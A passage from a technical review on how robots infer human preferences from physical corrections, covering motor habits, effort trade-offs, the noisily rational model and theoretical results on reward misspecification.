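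Use-dependent bias is strongest where it does the least harm to the task. *The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* describes an experiment by Diedrichsen and colleagues in which people's movements became more like their earlier ones in directions that didn't matter for the task, but showed little or no such change in directions that did. This is a problem for a robot that treats consistency as a sign of what people care about. Someone who doesn't mind how far away the mug is may still pull it towards themselves by the same amount every time.

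A stable bias isn't always a habit, though. *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* (2026) examines the consistent directional errors people make when they reach without seeing their hand, and attributes them to a mismatch between where people see a position and where they feel it to be.

The forces people exert on a robot moving round an ellipse at constant speed may not come from habit either. When people trace a curve themselves, their speed is roughly proportional to its curvature to the power −1/3. An ellipse three times as long as it is wide bends 27 times as sharply at its ends as along its sides, so the hand moves about three times as fast along the sides. In Northeastern University's *Making moves* (2017), Dagmar Sternad says people resisted the robot wherever it moved too fast or too slowly. Edraki and colleagues regard this link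 between speed and curvature as a limit on human control, so more practice might not remove it the way it could remove a habit.

### Saving effort without leaving the habit

People can keep a habit and still reduce the effort it takes. In *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*, Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010) studied a task with two good solutions. They compare it to keeping water in a glass when something shakes your arm, which you can do by stiffening or relaxing the arm.

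A motor shook people's wrists, and they had to keep the movement within 3 degrees. The researchers made the size of the shaking depend on how strongly people co-contracted, without telling them. High and low co-contraction both kept the movement within the limit, but levels in between did not. On some trials, people were free to choose their level of co-contraction. On others, they had to start at 30% or 70% of their maximum and could choose freely after five seconds.

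In the first group of five people, everyone used the free trials to repeat whichever solution they had just been made to use. People who had already used the low solution went back to the high one after the researchers made them start there, and stayed with it, although it took about 40 percentage points more co-contraction. Ten others did a version in which the two solutions gradually moved closer together. They also repeated the solution from the previous forced trials. Some repeated a jump from one solution to the other at about the same moment on each trial, although the shaking got worse during the jump. Asked about their strategy, eight of the ten said they had none beyond keeping the wrist within the limit.

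Within each solution, however, people saved effort. The shaking slowed during each trial, so they could have relaxed by about 0.12 percentage points per second without moving more. They relaxed by 0.25 points per second, accepting a little more movement. Ganesh and colleagues therefore conclude that people minimize error and effort locally but not globally. They tested people for only about an hour, and acknowledge that the task involved almost no voluntary movement.

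The noisily rational model assumes that people compare all the available actions. If the low solution saves 2 units of effort and β is 1, the model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time, whatever they did before. In this experiment, what people had just done was a much better predictor of their choice. A robot might therefore be right to assume that a person has somewhat reduced the effort of a push, but wrong to assume that they would have switched to a very different push if it were easier.

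### Telling a habit from a preference

Suppose someone only wants the mug lower, but habitually pulls it towards themselves with 1 newton of force while pushing it down. The pull varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 newton. Averaging 25 pushes reduces the typical random error to 0.2 newtons, but the habitual pull is still 1 newton. The robot can easily mistake this pull for a preference about distance, and more corrections will only make it more confident. If the robot has no feature for distance, the pull instead counts as wasted force and lowers β̂.

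Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace this kind of error to the assumption that each choice is independent. In their example, a person walks to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter. If the reward is known and depends only on distance, the noisily rational model still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same formula to policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation:

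P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In this model, good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person with a slightly bad policy keeps it. Once a person has taken route A for four days, policies that include route A become much more probable, so the model predicts route A again. In a cooperative cooking game, this model predicted people's behavior far better than the noisily rational model, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data.

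But Laidlaw and Dragan told their model what the reward was. A robot that has to infer the reward can explain route A as either a habit or a preference, and watching the same walk on more days won't show which it is. The robot needs to see the person in a different situation. For example, if a person always pulls the mug towards themselves, and so towards a window behind them, the robot could wait until they correct it from the other side of the table. Someone who wants the mug near the window will now push it away from themselves, while someone with a habit of pulling will move it away from the window. This test wouldn't distinguish a habit from a wish to have the mug within reach, or from pulling being easier for the arm, because either of those would also make the person pull from either side of the table.

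## Effort and precision when people correct a robot

Most of the evidence on effort so far comes from people moving their own arms. Bajcsy and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, asked participants in their robot studies to keep their effort low. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead let people correct a robot "whenever and however they saw fit". They write that no earlier work had tested whether people trade precision against physical effort, as methods for learning from corrections assume. Bobu and colleagues came closest when they analysed twelve people's pushes for wasted force, but they did so to detect missing features.

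Sixty people each supervised a seven-jointed robot arm through 64 trials. In each trial, the arm carried a coloured block towards a board, and the block belonged in the hole of the matching colour. A competent robot was on course to succeed in 75% of trials and an incompetent one in 25%. In half of the failures, the arm would have put the block in a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it would have missed the holes.

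The robot moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell early which hole the robot was heading for. Illegible motion started towards holes other than its target. Two levels of competence and three kinds of motion made six groups of ten people.

Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, it followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus. Unlike the arm that carried the mug, this one moved easily when pushed instead of pulling back like a spring. When people let go, it continued to the nearest hole. Corrections therefore took less effort than they would on a stiff robot, and people could succeed even if they let go some distance from the hole.

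### More effort, slightly better results

Wang and colleagues analysed the first correction in each trial, 1,950 in all. They measured precision by how close the gripper was to the correct position and angle when the correction ended, and effort by adding up the torque on the robot's joints during the correction. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if more effortful corrections are always more precise, and 0 if effort and precision are unrelated.

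| Robot's motion | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.18 (461 corrections) | 0.05 (175) |
| Illegible | 0.17 (482) | 0.02 (153) |
| Legible | 0.01 (468) | 0.07 (211) |

All six correlations are positive, and Wang and colleagues take them as empirical support for the assumed trade-off, but the support is weak. Even at a correlation of 0.18, differences in effort account for only about 3% of the variation in the ranking by precision. If we treat every correction as independent, only the two largest correlations differ significantly from zero.

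However, the corrections are not independent. The 461 in the first cell came from ten people, about 46 each. If some people pushed harder and also took more care, the pooled data would show a positive correlation even if no individual was more precise when pushing harder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating trials as independent may have inflated their statistics.

They also report that with the incompetent robot, the correlation was significantly weaker for legible than for predictable motion (p = 0.0075), and they advise researchers to rely less on the trade-off in that case. This difference is weak evidence, though, because the appendix lists eleven such comparisons. Under the correction for multiple tests that they describe, the smallest of eleven p-values would have to be below about 0.0045 to be significant.

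The measure of effort also differs from the penalty in the models. A torque of 2 newton-metres for three seconds and one of 6 newton-metres for one second both add up to 6, but the totals are 12 and 36 if we square the torque first, as λ‖uₕ‖² does. If torques in opposite directions cancel in the sum, as the description implies, someone who nudges a block left and then right to line it up will seem to have made almost no effort. Slow corrections accumulate more torque than quick ones of the same strength, so part of the correlation could mean only that people who take longer are more precise.

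### Why a correlation is not enough

A positive correlation shows that more effort goes with better results, but not that people chose the least effort for the result they got. Someone who always used twice the necessary force could still be more precise on the trials where they pushed harder.

Someone who saves effort could even produce a negative correlation between effort and precision. The person in the earlier example, with an effort weight of r = 0.25, corrects 80% of any error. If the robot is 10 centimetres off, they move it 8 centimetres and leave an error of 2. If it is 20 centimetres off, they move it 16 and leave 4. The larger correction takes more effort and ends less precisely, although the person makes the same trade-off both times. The robot's errors in this experiment varied in size, so this effect may have hidden part of a real trade-off.

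A better experiment would change how much effort a correction takes and keep everything else the same. Suppose a person wants the arm lowered by a distance d, and a spring of stiffness k holds it on its path. Lowering it by x takes a force of kx, so the person minimizes

(d − x)² + λk²x²

which gives x = d/(1 + λk²). If λk² is 0.25, they lower the arm by 80% of d. If the experimenter doubles the stiffness, λk² becomes 1 and they lower it by only 50%. Someone who didn't mind effort would lower it equally far both times.

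This comparison would also separate the effects of effort and noise. A stiffer spring needs more force, but each newton of error moves the arm less. If the random error in a push is a fixed fraction c of its force, these two effects cancel, and the arm's position varies by cx at any stiffness. A person who minimizes only error should therefore aim for d/(1 + c²) with both springs.

An experimenter could test whether people choose the least effort for a given result by offering two equally good corrections, such as moving the mug round a vase on the left or on the right, and making the robot stiffer on one side. After some practice, the experimenter would make the other side stiffer instead. People should then switch sides if they are saving effort rather than following a habit. EMG would show whether the easier push on the robot was also easier for the muscles. People might well not switch,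 given how firmly they kept to their usual paths in force fields that made those paths more effortful.

### When people step in

Wang and colleagues found that people corrected a competent robot earlier than an incompetent one when the motion was predictable or legible. They had expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore correct it later. With predictable motion, people first corrected the competent robot after 13.5 seconds on average, when 14% of its path remained, and the incompetent one after 14.3 seconds, when 5% remained. With legible motion, the averages were 13.6 seconds and 16% for the competent robot, and 14.8 seconds and 4% for the incompetent one.

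People also corrected the competent robot when its apparent goal was closer to the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Unnecessary corrections are a simpler explanation for part of the result. The competent robot was on course to fail only 480 times across its 30 participants, yet they corrected it 539 times, so at least 59 corrections were unnecessary. When a robot is already heading for the right hole, its apparent goal is close to the right one, so unnecessary corrections lower the average distance between the two.

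In each of these groups, people typically waited until the robot had covered more than four-fifths of its path. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same task. Many corrections came very late, and early ones were too rare to analyse separately. The paper cites the 2025 study as the source of its data, so it is not an independent replication.

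They trained a network to predict when people would step in from seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal and how consistent its velocity was. This network predicted corrections better than one that used only a Boltzmann measure of path efficiency. That baseline assumes people care only about path length, so its worse predictions are stronger evidence against this choice of reward than against the noisily rational model in general. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions, which suggests people pay more attention to how a robot is moving than to how far it still has to go.

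Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a similar dependence on recent history when eight people supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. The participants took over by remote control, so the study didn't measure the effort of pushing. The researchers trained a separate program on each task to estimate how good each situation and action was. By these estimates, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but progress had usually stalled or reversed over the steps before a takeover.

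The corrections were often poor. They scored worse than full human demonstrations and did not consistently bring the robot closer to finishing the task. Some followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right.

### Reading a missing correction as approval

If people step in only when progress stalls, the absence of a correction may still mean that they expect the robot to succeed, but it doesn't mean that they liked each movement up to that point. Wang and colleagues tested the link between corrections and expected success by counting missed corrections, where the robot was on course to fail and the person didn't step in, and unnecessary ones, where the robot would have succeeded anyway.

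The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the incompetent robot and 2.8% with the competent one (p < 0.0001). When the robot would have succeeded without help, people still corrected the incompetent one 2.0% of the time and the competent one 9.8% of the time (p = 0.017). However, the missed-correction rates are inconsistent with the number of corrections in the paper's appendix.

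| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on course to fail | 1,440 | 480 |
| Trials on course to succeed | 480 | 1,440 |
| Corrections implied by the reported rates | 1,287 | 608 |
| Corrections implied if the two missed rates are switched | 1,409 | 567 |
| Corrections in the appendix | 1,411 | 539 |

The counts fit much better if the labels on the two missed-correction rates are swapped. The share of uncorrected trials that ended in failure also fits better. Wang and colleagues report this share as 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, but their missed-correction rates imply about 26% and 1%, respectively. Swapping the rates gives about 8% and 4%, which is close to the reported shares if their labels are also swapped.

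If the labels are wrong, people missed more failures by the competent robot, as Wang and colleagues originally predicted based on trust. That would remove much of the support for the idea that people give an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt. People gave the competent robot at least 59 unnecessary corrections, which is at least 4.1% of the times it would have succeeded, so the 2.0% rate can't be for that robot.

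A robot can still learn something from a missing correction under either reading of the labels. With the labels switched, people left 98% of the incompetent robot's successes uncorrected but only 2.8% of its failures, so a missing correction multiplies the odds of success by about 35. For the competent robot, the factor is about 8. With the labels as printed, the factors are about 9 for the incompetent robot and 32 for the competent one. Until someone checks the original data, a cautious designer could use 8 for both robots.

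Even a factor of 35 applies only to the outcomes of finished trials. Halfway along the path, almost nobody had corrected the robot, whether or not it was about to fail. Participants believed that their bonus depended on where the block ended up, so they had little reason to correct the illegible robot when it swung towards the wrong hole before reaching the right one. A robot that took their inaction as approval of its whole path could wrongly infer that people prefer detours.

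People may also go along with a motion because it is easier. In *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans*, De Vicariis, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) linked 30 pairs of people by a virtual elastic band while they moved through four points in a loop. The researchers had first shown the two partners different paths. In some pairs, one partner had seen a smooth circle and the other a diamond that required stopping at each point. The partner with the circle tended to lead, and the other gradually gave up the diamond. De Vicariis and colleagues conclude that partners use the connection to simplify the task and minimize effort. But a circle is also smoother and easier to predict. Nobody had a reason to prefer the diamond, either, so the result may not extend to someone who wants a particular path.

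### Pushing to be understood

So far, the person has only wanted the robot to do the task properly. A person who believes the robot is learning may also want to be understood, and so may push harder than the task requires.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled this difference for demonstrations. In their model, someone who is just doing a task follows the noisily rational model. Someone who is showing it thinks about what an observer would infer, and chooses a path with probability

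P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | path)^α

where a larger α means a more determined teacher.

The model predicts that people will exaggerate their pushes. Suppose people who want a small change push with about 5 newtons and people who want a large one with about 10, each with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the robot initially considers the two wishes equally likely. After a push of 10 newtons, the robot assigns an 88% probability to the large change. After a push of 12, it assigns 97%, so someone who wants the large change has a reason to push harder. This exaggeration helps if the robot only has to choose between the two wishes. But under the basic update rule, 12 newtons changes the weights 20% more than 10 newtons would, so the robot overestimates how much the person cares.

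Ho and colleagues tested their model with people moving through grids on a computer screen. In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner watching them would do. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer. People whose bonus depended on the partner took that route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those whose bonus depended on reaching the goal (p < 0.001).

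In the second experiment, 58 people crossed coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it made detours over several safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth between them. A standard reward-inference algorithm learned the value of the tiles better from the demonstrations, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

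This is good evidence that people give up efficiency to teach, but extra steps on a screen take almost no effort. Pushing a robot harder takes more, so people may exaggerate less with a robot, or exaggerate by changing the direction or timing of a push instead of its strength.

Research on physically linked people provides some indirect evidence. *Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots* (Sawers and Ting, 2014) reports that partners moving an object together use more force than either does alone, and that some of this force doesn't directly help move the object. Linked pairs resist disturbances less well than individuals, which counts against an early explanation that pulling against each other steadies the pair. Another explanation is that the extra force stiffens the arm and makes each partner more sensitive to the other's movements.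 If so, the force would help people sense their partner, whether or not they meant to communicate anything.

Most of those pairs had no assigned teacher. Sawers and Ting found almost no research on the forces people use when they physically guide a learner. They describe one study of therapists training patients to walk, in which experienced therapists applied substantially different forces from one another. If people who correct robots vary as much, a robot can't account for exaggeration by subtracting the same amount from every push.

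People who want to teach a robot can still be bad at it. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports experiments with 30 and 36 people, who had difficulty giving a robot effective demonstrations. Guidance and feedback improved their teaching efficiency by about 169% to 180%. Overly strong corrections can also reflect personal style. The method in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) learns how much each person over- or under-corrects and how early or late their feedback comes, and adjusts for both.

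The study by Wang and colleagues can't separate the force people use to teach a robot from the force they use to complete the task, because all 60 participants believed that the robot was learning. In a follow-up, researchers could tell half the participants that the robot learns from each correction and the other half that it discards each one when the trial ends. If the first group pushed harder to get the same block into the same hole, the difference would measure how much force people add to teach the robot.

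## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred reward

People violate the assumptions of the basic update rule when they push harder to be understood, push out of habit, or push with a tense arm. No model of a person will be exactly right, so the important questions for a robot are how far each kind of mistake shifts the inferred reward and whether further corrections would repair it.

### Noise, effort cost and bias

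Suppose a robot has to estimate one weight, and each correction measures that weight with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If the robot assumes 0.5 instead, it will be overconfident. After 100 corrections its estimate will typically be off by 0.1, but it will calculate an uncertainty of 0.05. The estimate still approaches the true weight as corrections accumulate. When people choose between fixed options, a wrong β also rescales the weights. For example, assuming half the true β doubles all of them. The ratios between weights stay the same, so the robot plans the same path unless it has to balance the inferred reward against something with a fixed scale, such as its own energy use.

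A wrong effort cost can have an equally mild effect. If λ is half what it should be in every direction, the rule θ = 2λu halves every weight but doesn't change their ratios. But if the robot misjudges which directions are harder, as in the earlier example of downward and outward pushes, the ratios will be wrong in the same way each time.

Suppose each correction is 0.5 too high on average, perhaps because of a habit that the robot's model leaves out. The table compares this systematic bias with the posterior standard deviation, the robot's own measure of its remaining uncertainty.

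| Corrections | Bias in the estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Bias in posterior standard deviations | Chance that the robot's 95% range contains the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 83% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1% |

Once the robot is this confident in a wrong estimate, better evidence hardly changes it. Even if the 101st correction showed the true weight exactly, the estimate would typically move by only 0.005.

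Bias causes more error than noise once the number of corrections exceeds (noise/bias)², which is 4 in this example and would be 100 for a bias of 0.1. Noise therefore matters more when a visitor corrects a robot three times, but bias does when the same person corrects it for months.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. They infer a reward from demonstrations in several environments and bound the loss from acting on it. Part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations, but the rest is proportional to how poorly the demonstrator serves their own goals, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias". If only the robot's estimate of the noise level is wrong, this second part grows with the square of the relative error, so a 50% error adds 25 times as much to the bound as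 a 10% error.

The proof assumes that the person acts well according to a slightly wrong reward that stays the same in every environment. This could describe someone who has misunderstood the task, but not someone who habitually pulls the mug towards themselves, because their apparent preference changes when they move to the other side of the table.

### A tiny bias with an enormous effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the person guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the person's true probability of taking an action and the model's probability, and it is zero if the two agree for every action. They measured the reward error by the squared distance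 between the true reward weights and the weights that make the observed actions most probable under the model.

Their first theorem shows that a small divergence between the model and the person can lead the robot to get the person's reward badly wrong. For any model, any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the robot's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

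In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The person picks 1, so a robot with the noisily rational model infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person has a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the quirk accounts for fewer than one choice in a thousand, and the divergence is only around 0.01, even though the robot's estimate of θ is off by nearly 1.

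Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the actions the robot happened to observe. Muscle noise makes such a precise bias physically impossible for pushes. Someone trying to hold exactly 10 newtons produces forces that vary by a tenth of a newton or more, so no one can favour forces within a trillionth of the range. Any bias in a real push has to be broad, and a broad bias strong enough to mislead the robot badly will usually produce a large divergence too.

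### When a small error stays small

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under two assumptions. The first is that exactly one θ fits the data best under the true model of the person. The second is that both the true model and the robot's model are strongly log-concave in θ, which means that for some positive constant c,

log P(action | θ′) ≤ log P(action | θ) + slope × (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)(θ′ − θ)²

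where the slope is that of log P at θ. In words, if we plot the log-probability of an action against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then, on average over data sets,

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

with the divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so it lowers the bound on the error itself by about 30%.

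The biased corrections in the table meet both assumptions. Their divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 and c is 1, so by the theorem the robot's squared error is at most 0.25, which equals the square of the bias. This bound is the same after 4 corrections as after 100, and it does not limit how overconfident the robot can become.

The guarantee also weakens as c shrinks. In the noisily rational model with linear rewards and β = 1, c can't exceed the variance of any feature across the person's options. If a stiff wrist joint means that pushes hardly tilt the cup, the variance of the tilt might be 0.01, and a divergence of 0.01 would then allow a squared error of 2. In the shortcut that Losey and colleagues use, the log-probability is linear in θ, so c is zero and the guarantee gives no bound.

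### Whether people's pushes meet the assumptions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that most real problems violate the first assumption because several rewards fit the data equally well. This happens with pushes. If every low route for the mug also passes close to the laptop, no push along those routes can separate a preference about the mug's height from one about its distance from the laptop. They also object that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds.

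The motor evidence for log-concavity is mixed. Signal-dependent noise violates the assumption but hardly affects the robot's best estimate. Suppose the standard deviation of a push is 10% of the intended force, and the robot measures 10 newtons. The log-probability is concave for intended forces up to about 15 newtons and convex beyond that. But at 15 newtons the probability has already fallen to about 0.3% of its peak, and there is still only one peak.

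Pauses in effort are a more serious violation. If people leave small errors alone, as the work of Berret and colleagues suggests they might, then not pushing is equally likely for every preference below some threshold, so the curve is flat there and c is zero. Habit can flatten the curve completely. In the experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, people mostly repeated whichever level of co-contraction they had just used. To the extent that someone repeats their last push regardless of what they want now, the push carries no information about θ.

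Hong and colleagues give another kind of exception, a small grid in which moving up is the best choice only if θ is below 4 or above 6. A person correcting a robot could produce the same pattern by switching between two routes around an obstacle as their preference strengthens. Under any of these violations, the reward error may still be small, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues were more encouraging than their first theorem. In three grid worlds, a simulated person headed for a goal worth 3 points, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1 point. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the person either underestimated this rate or cared too much about near-term rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, the simulated player either misjudged the engines or was still learning. In all these tests, the reward error grew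 at most in proportion to the divergence.

They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings, mixed this imitation with a near-optimal player in varying proportions, and used each mixture as the model of the person. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the share of human behaviour rose.

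But mixing moves the model straight towards the truth, whereas a new theory of human behaviour might improve some predictions and spoil others. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer, so none could show the most typical error with pushes, in which the robot mistakes a habit or side effect for a preference about a second feature.

### The cost of assuming rationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the harm done by people's biases with the harm done by ignoring them. They simulated people who were, to varying degrees, short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses or overconfident in their control of events. In one set of tests, the robot had to identify the true reward among 64 possibilities in small random environments.

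When the robot knew the person's bias, nearly every type of bias had some strength at which the robot learned more than from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the robot learned almost nothing from them. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed what they wanted.

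Effort can make pushes more informative in a similar way. In the earlier model of corrections, if the squared error has weight w and effort has weight r, the best correction removes a fraction w/(w + r) of the error. With r = 0, everyone corrects the whole error, however little they care about it. With r = 0.25, someone with w = 1 corrects 80% and someone with w = 4 corrects 94%, so a robot that knows r can tell them apart. If the robot wrongly assumes r = 0.5, it infers weights of 2 and 8, which are twice the true values but in the right ratio.

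Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as noisily rational harmed the robot's inference far more than any of the biases did. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. A short-sighted person, for instance, may walk to a small nearby reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one, but the robot concludes that the larger one is worth little to them.

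Approximate models did much better. In many cases the robot's model only needed the right type of bias, even if the strength was wrong. The bias of 0.5 in the table shows why this is plausible. A robot that subtracted an assumed bias of 0.3 would be left with 0.2, and bias would overtake noise after 25 corrections instead of 4. But subtracting more than 1 would be worse than subtracting nothing. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, each with a single bias. A person pushing a robot may have a habit, an unusual dislike of effort and a stiff arm all at once, which makes the type of bias much harder to identify.

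### Pushes that were never an option

A robot also has to make an assumption about which options the person had. In the noisily rational model, the probability of a choice depends on the alternatives, so including an option the person never had can change the inferred reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

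The test used four grid worlds with lava and 24 simulated pairs of choice sets for each type of mistake. Regret measures how much worse the robot did, by the person's true reward, than it would have done if it had known the person's real options. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Best option | Set of options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the person | Too small | 0.04 |
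| Open to the person | Too large | −0.04 |
| Open to the person | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Not open to the person | Too large | 0.228 |
| Not open to the person | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The large mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, while the worst case in the last row reached 24.7. With 24 cases, the mean has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is only a rough estimate. These failures happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, which leads the robot to infer that they want the opposite of what they do want.

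The same can happen with pushes that a person can't comfortably make. Suppose a robot is about to carry the mug past a laptop with 5 centimetres to spare, and the person wants more clearance. From their chair they can pull the arm towards them, which gives 8 centimetres. Lifting it would give 15 and pushing it away would give 20, but they can't reach far enough to do either, so they pull. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the person gaining or losing 0.2 units of reward per centimetre of clearance, and it uses β = 1.

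| Options the robot assumes | Probability it gives to "wants more clearance" |
|---|---|
| Leave alone, pull (the real options) | 65% |
| Leave alone, pull, lift, push away | 16% |
| Pull, lift, push away | 8% |

In the last row, the robot assumes that anyone who touches the arm has already ruled out leaving it alone. Pulling then looks like a deliberate choice of the least clearance available. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options as the safer choice. This helps here, but the robot still reaches the wrong conclusion. The methods of Losey and colleagues and of Bobu and colleagues resemble the middle row, since their modelled person can push in any direction with the same effort.

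An impossible push is one that would take infinite effort, so a wrong choice set is an extreme case of a wrong effort model. A push that is only uncomfortable has a weaker version of the same effect. Wang and Fitzgerald compare a corrected path only with the path it replaced. This avoids much of the problem because the person could certainly have kept the original path by leaving the robot alone.

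### One push, many explanations

A robot that tries to learn a person's biases along with their reward can't determine both from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

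Someone who pushes the mug down may want it low and push sensibly. They may instead want it high and always do the opposite of what would help, or want nothing in particular and push down regardless of their reward. All three explanations predict the same pushes, so the robot couldn't tell them apart even if it watched the person in every possible environment.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one. The explanation with no reward is probably simpler than any realistic account of a person. These arguments depend on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has managed to define "reasonable"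 precisely.

The explanation in which the person wants nothing is an extreme form of habit. The effort model is also ambiguous. If a push is partly downward and partly outward, and the robot doesn't know how hard each direction is for the person, any pair of positive weights on height and distance can make that push the best one. But the weights must be positive. The robot can rule out a wish for the mug to go up just by assuming that people prefer less effort and don't work against their own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and show that some are necessary, but they don't show that the necessary ones are implausible.

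Motor experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends a similar approach for machine learning, collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity to the agent's beliefs about the world. For example, a hard push might come from someone who cares a lot about the mug or from someone who wrongly expects the robot to be stiff.

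Even with the right planner, several rewards can lead to the same best behaviour, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. Observing a person under different conditions can reduce this ambiguity. Villin and colleagues choose the conditions that will reveal most about the reward, and learn equally useful rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compare against. They still need to know how the person turns a reward into behaviour.

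### Which errors the noisily rational model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes in the model of the person are harmless when data are unlimited. If the robot only needs a reward that leads to the correct optimal behaviour, the noisily rational model works for any person who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best one most often, whatever the shape of the noise. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal person is not robust to any mistakes.

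Suppose someone wants the mug lower and pushes straight down 50% of the time, down and towards themselves 40% of the time, and not at all 10% of the time. The robot will learn that straight down is best. If a habit swaps the first two percentages, the robot will learn that the person wants the mug closer, and no further data will change this. The proofs cover a finite number of actions. The condition is probably much harder to meet when forces vary continuously, because even a slight habit shifts the most likely push away from the best one.

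A robot may also need to rank all the courses of action correctly, for instance because it can't always take the best one. In that case, β is the only part of the model that can be wrong without making the ranking wrong.

In their 2024 work on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate replaced this all-or-nothing test with a distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all courses of action identically and can be as large as 1. They proved that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a very large distance. The reason is easiest to see when people have only a slight preference. With β = 1, someone who gains 0.01 units of reward from pushing down does so 50.25% of the time, and someone who loses 0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between their rewards is as large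 as possible, but a bias of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one person's reward for the other's.

The theorem therefore treats reversing a preference that the person barely holds as a very large error, even though the error hardly matters by the person's own standards. The distance that Hong and colleagues use has the opposite fault, because it treats weights of 0.01 and −0.01 as nearly the same even though a robot that maximizes them will do opposite things.

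Skalse and Abate also proved that even a tiny mistake about how the person discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the world, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The second mistake matters more for physical corrections, since designers choose by hand how far a push bends the path. But these proofs allow every possible reward, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set might exclude the worst cases. A robot with weights on three features has a very narrow set of possible rewards. Nobody has worked out how much a narrow set helps with pushes, and it only helps if it includes the person's real preferences.

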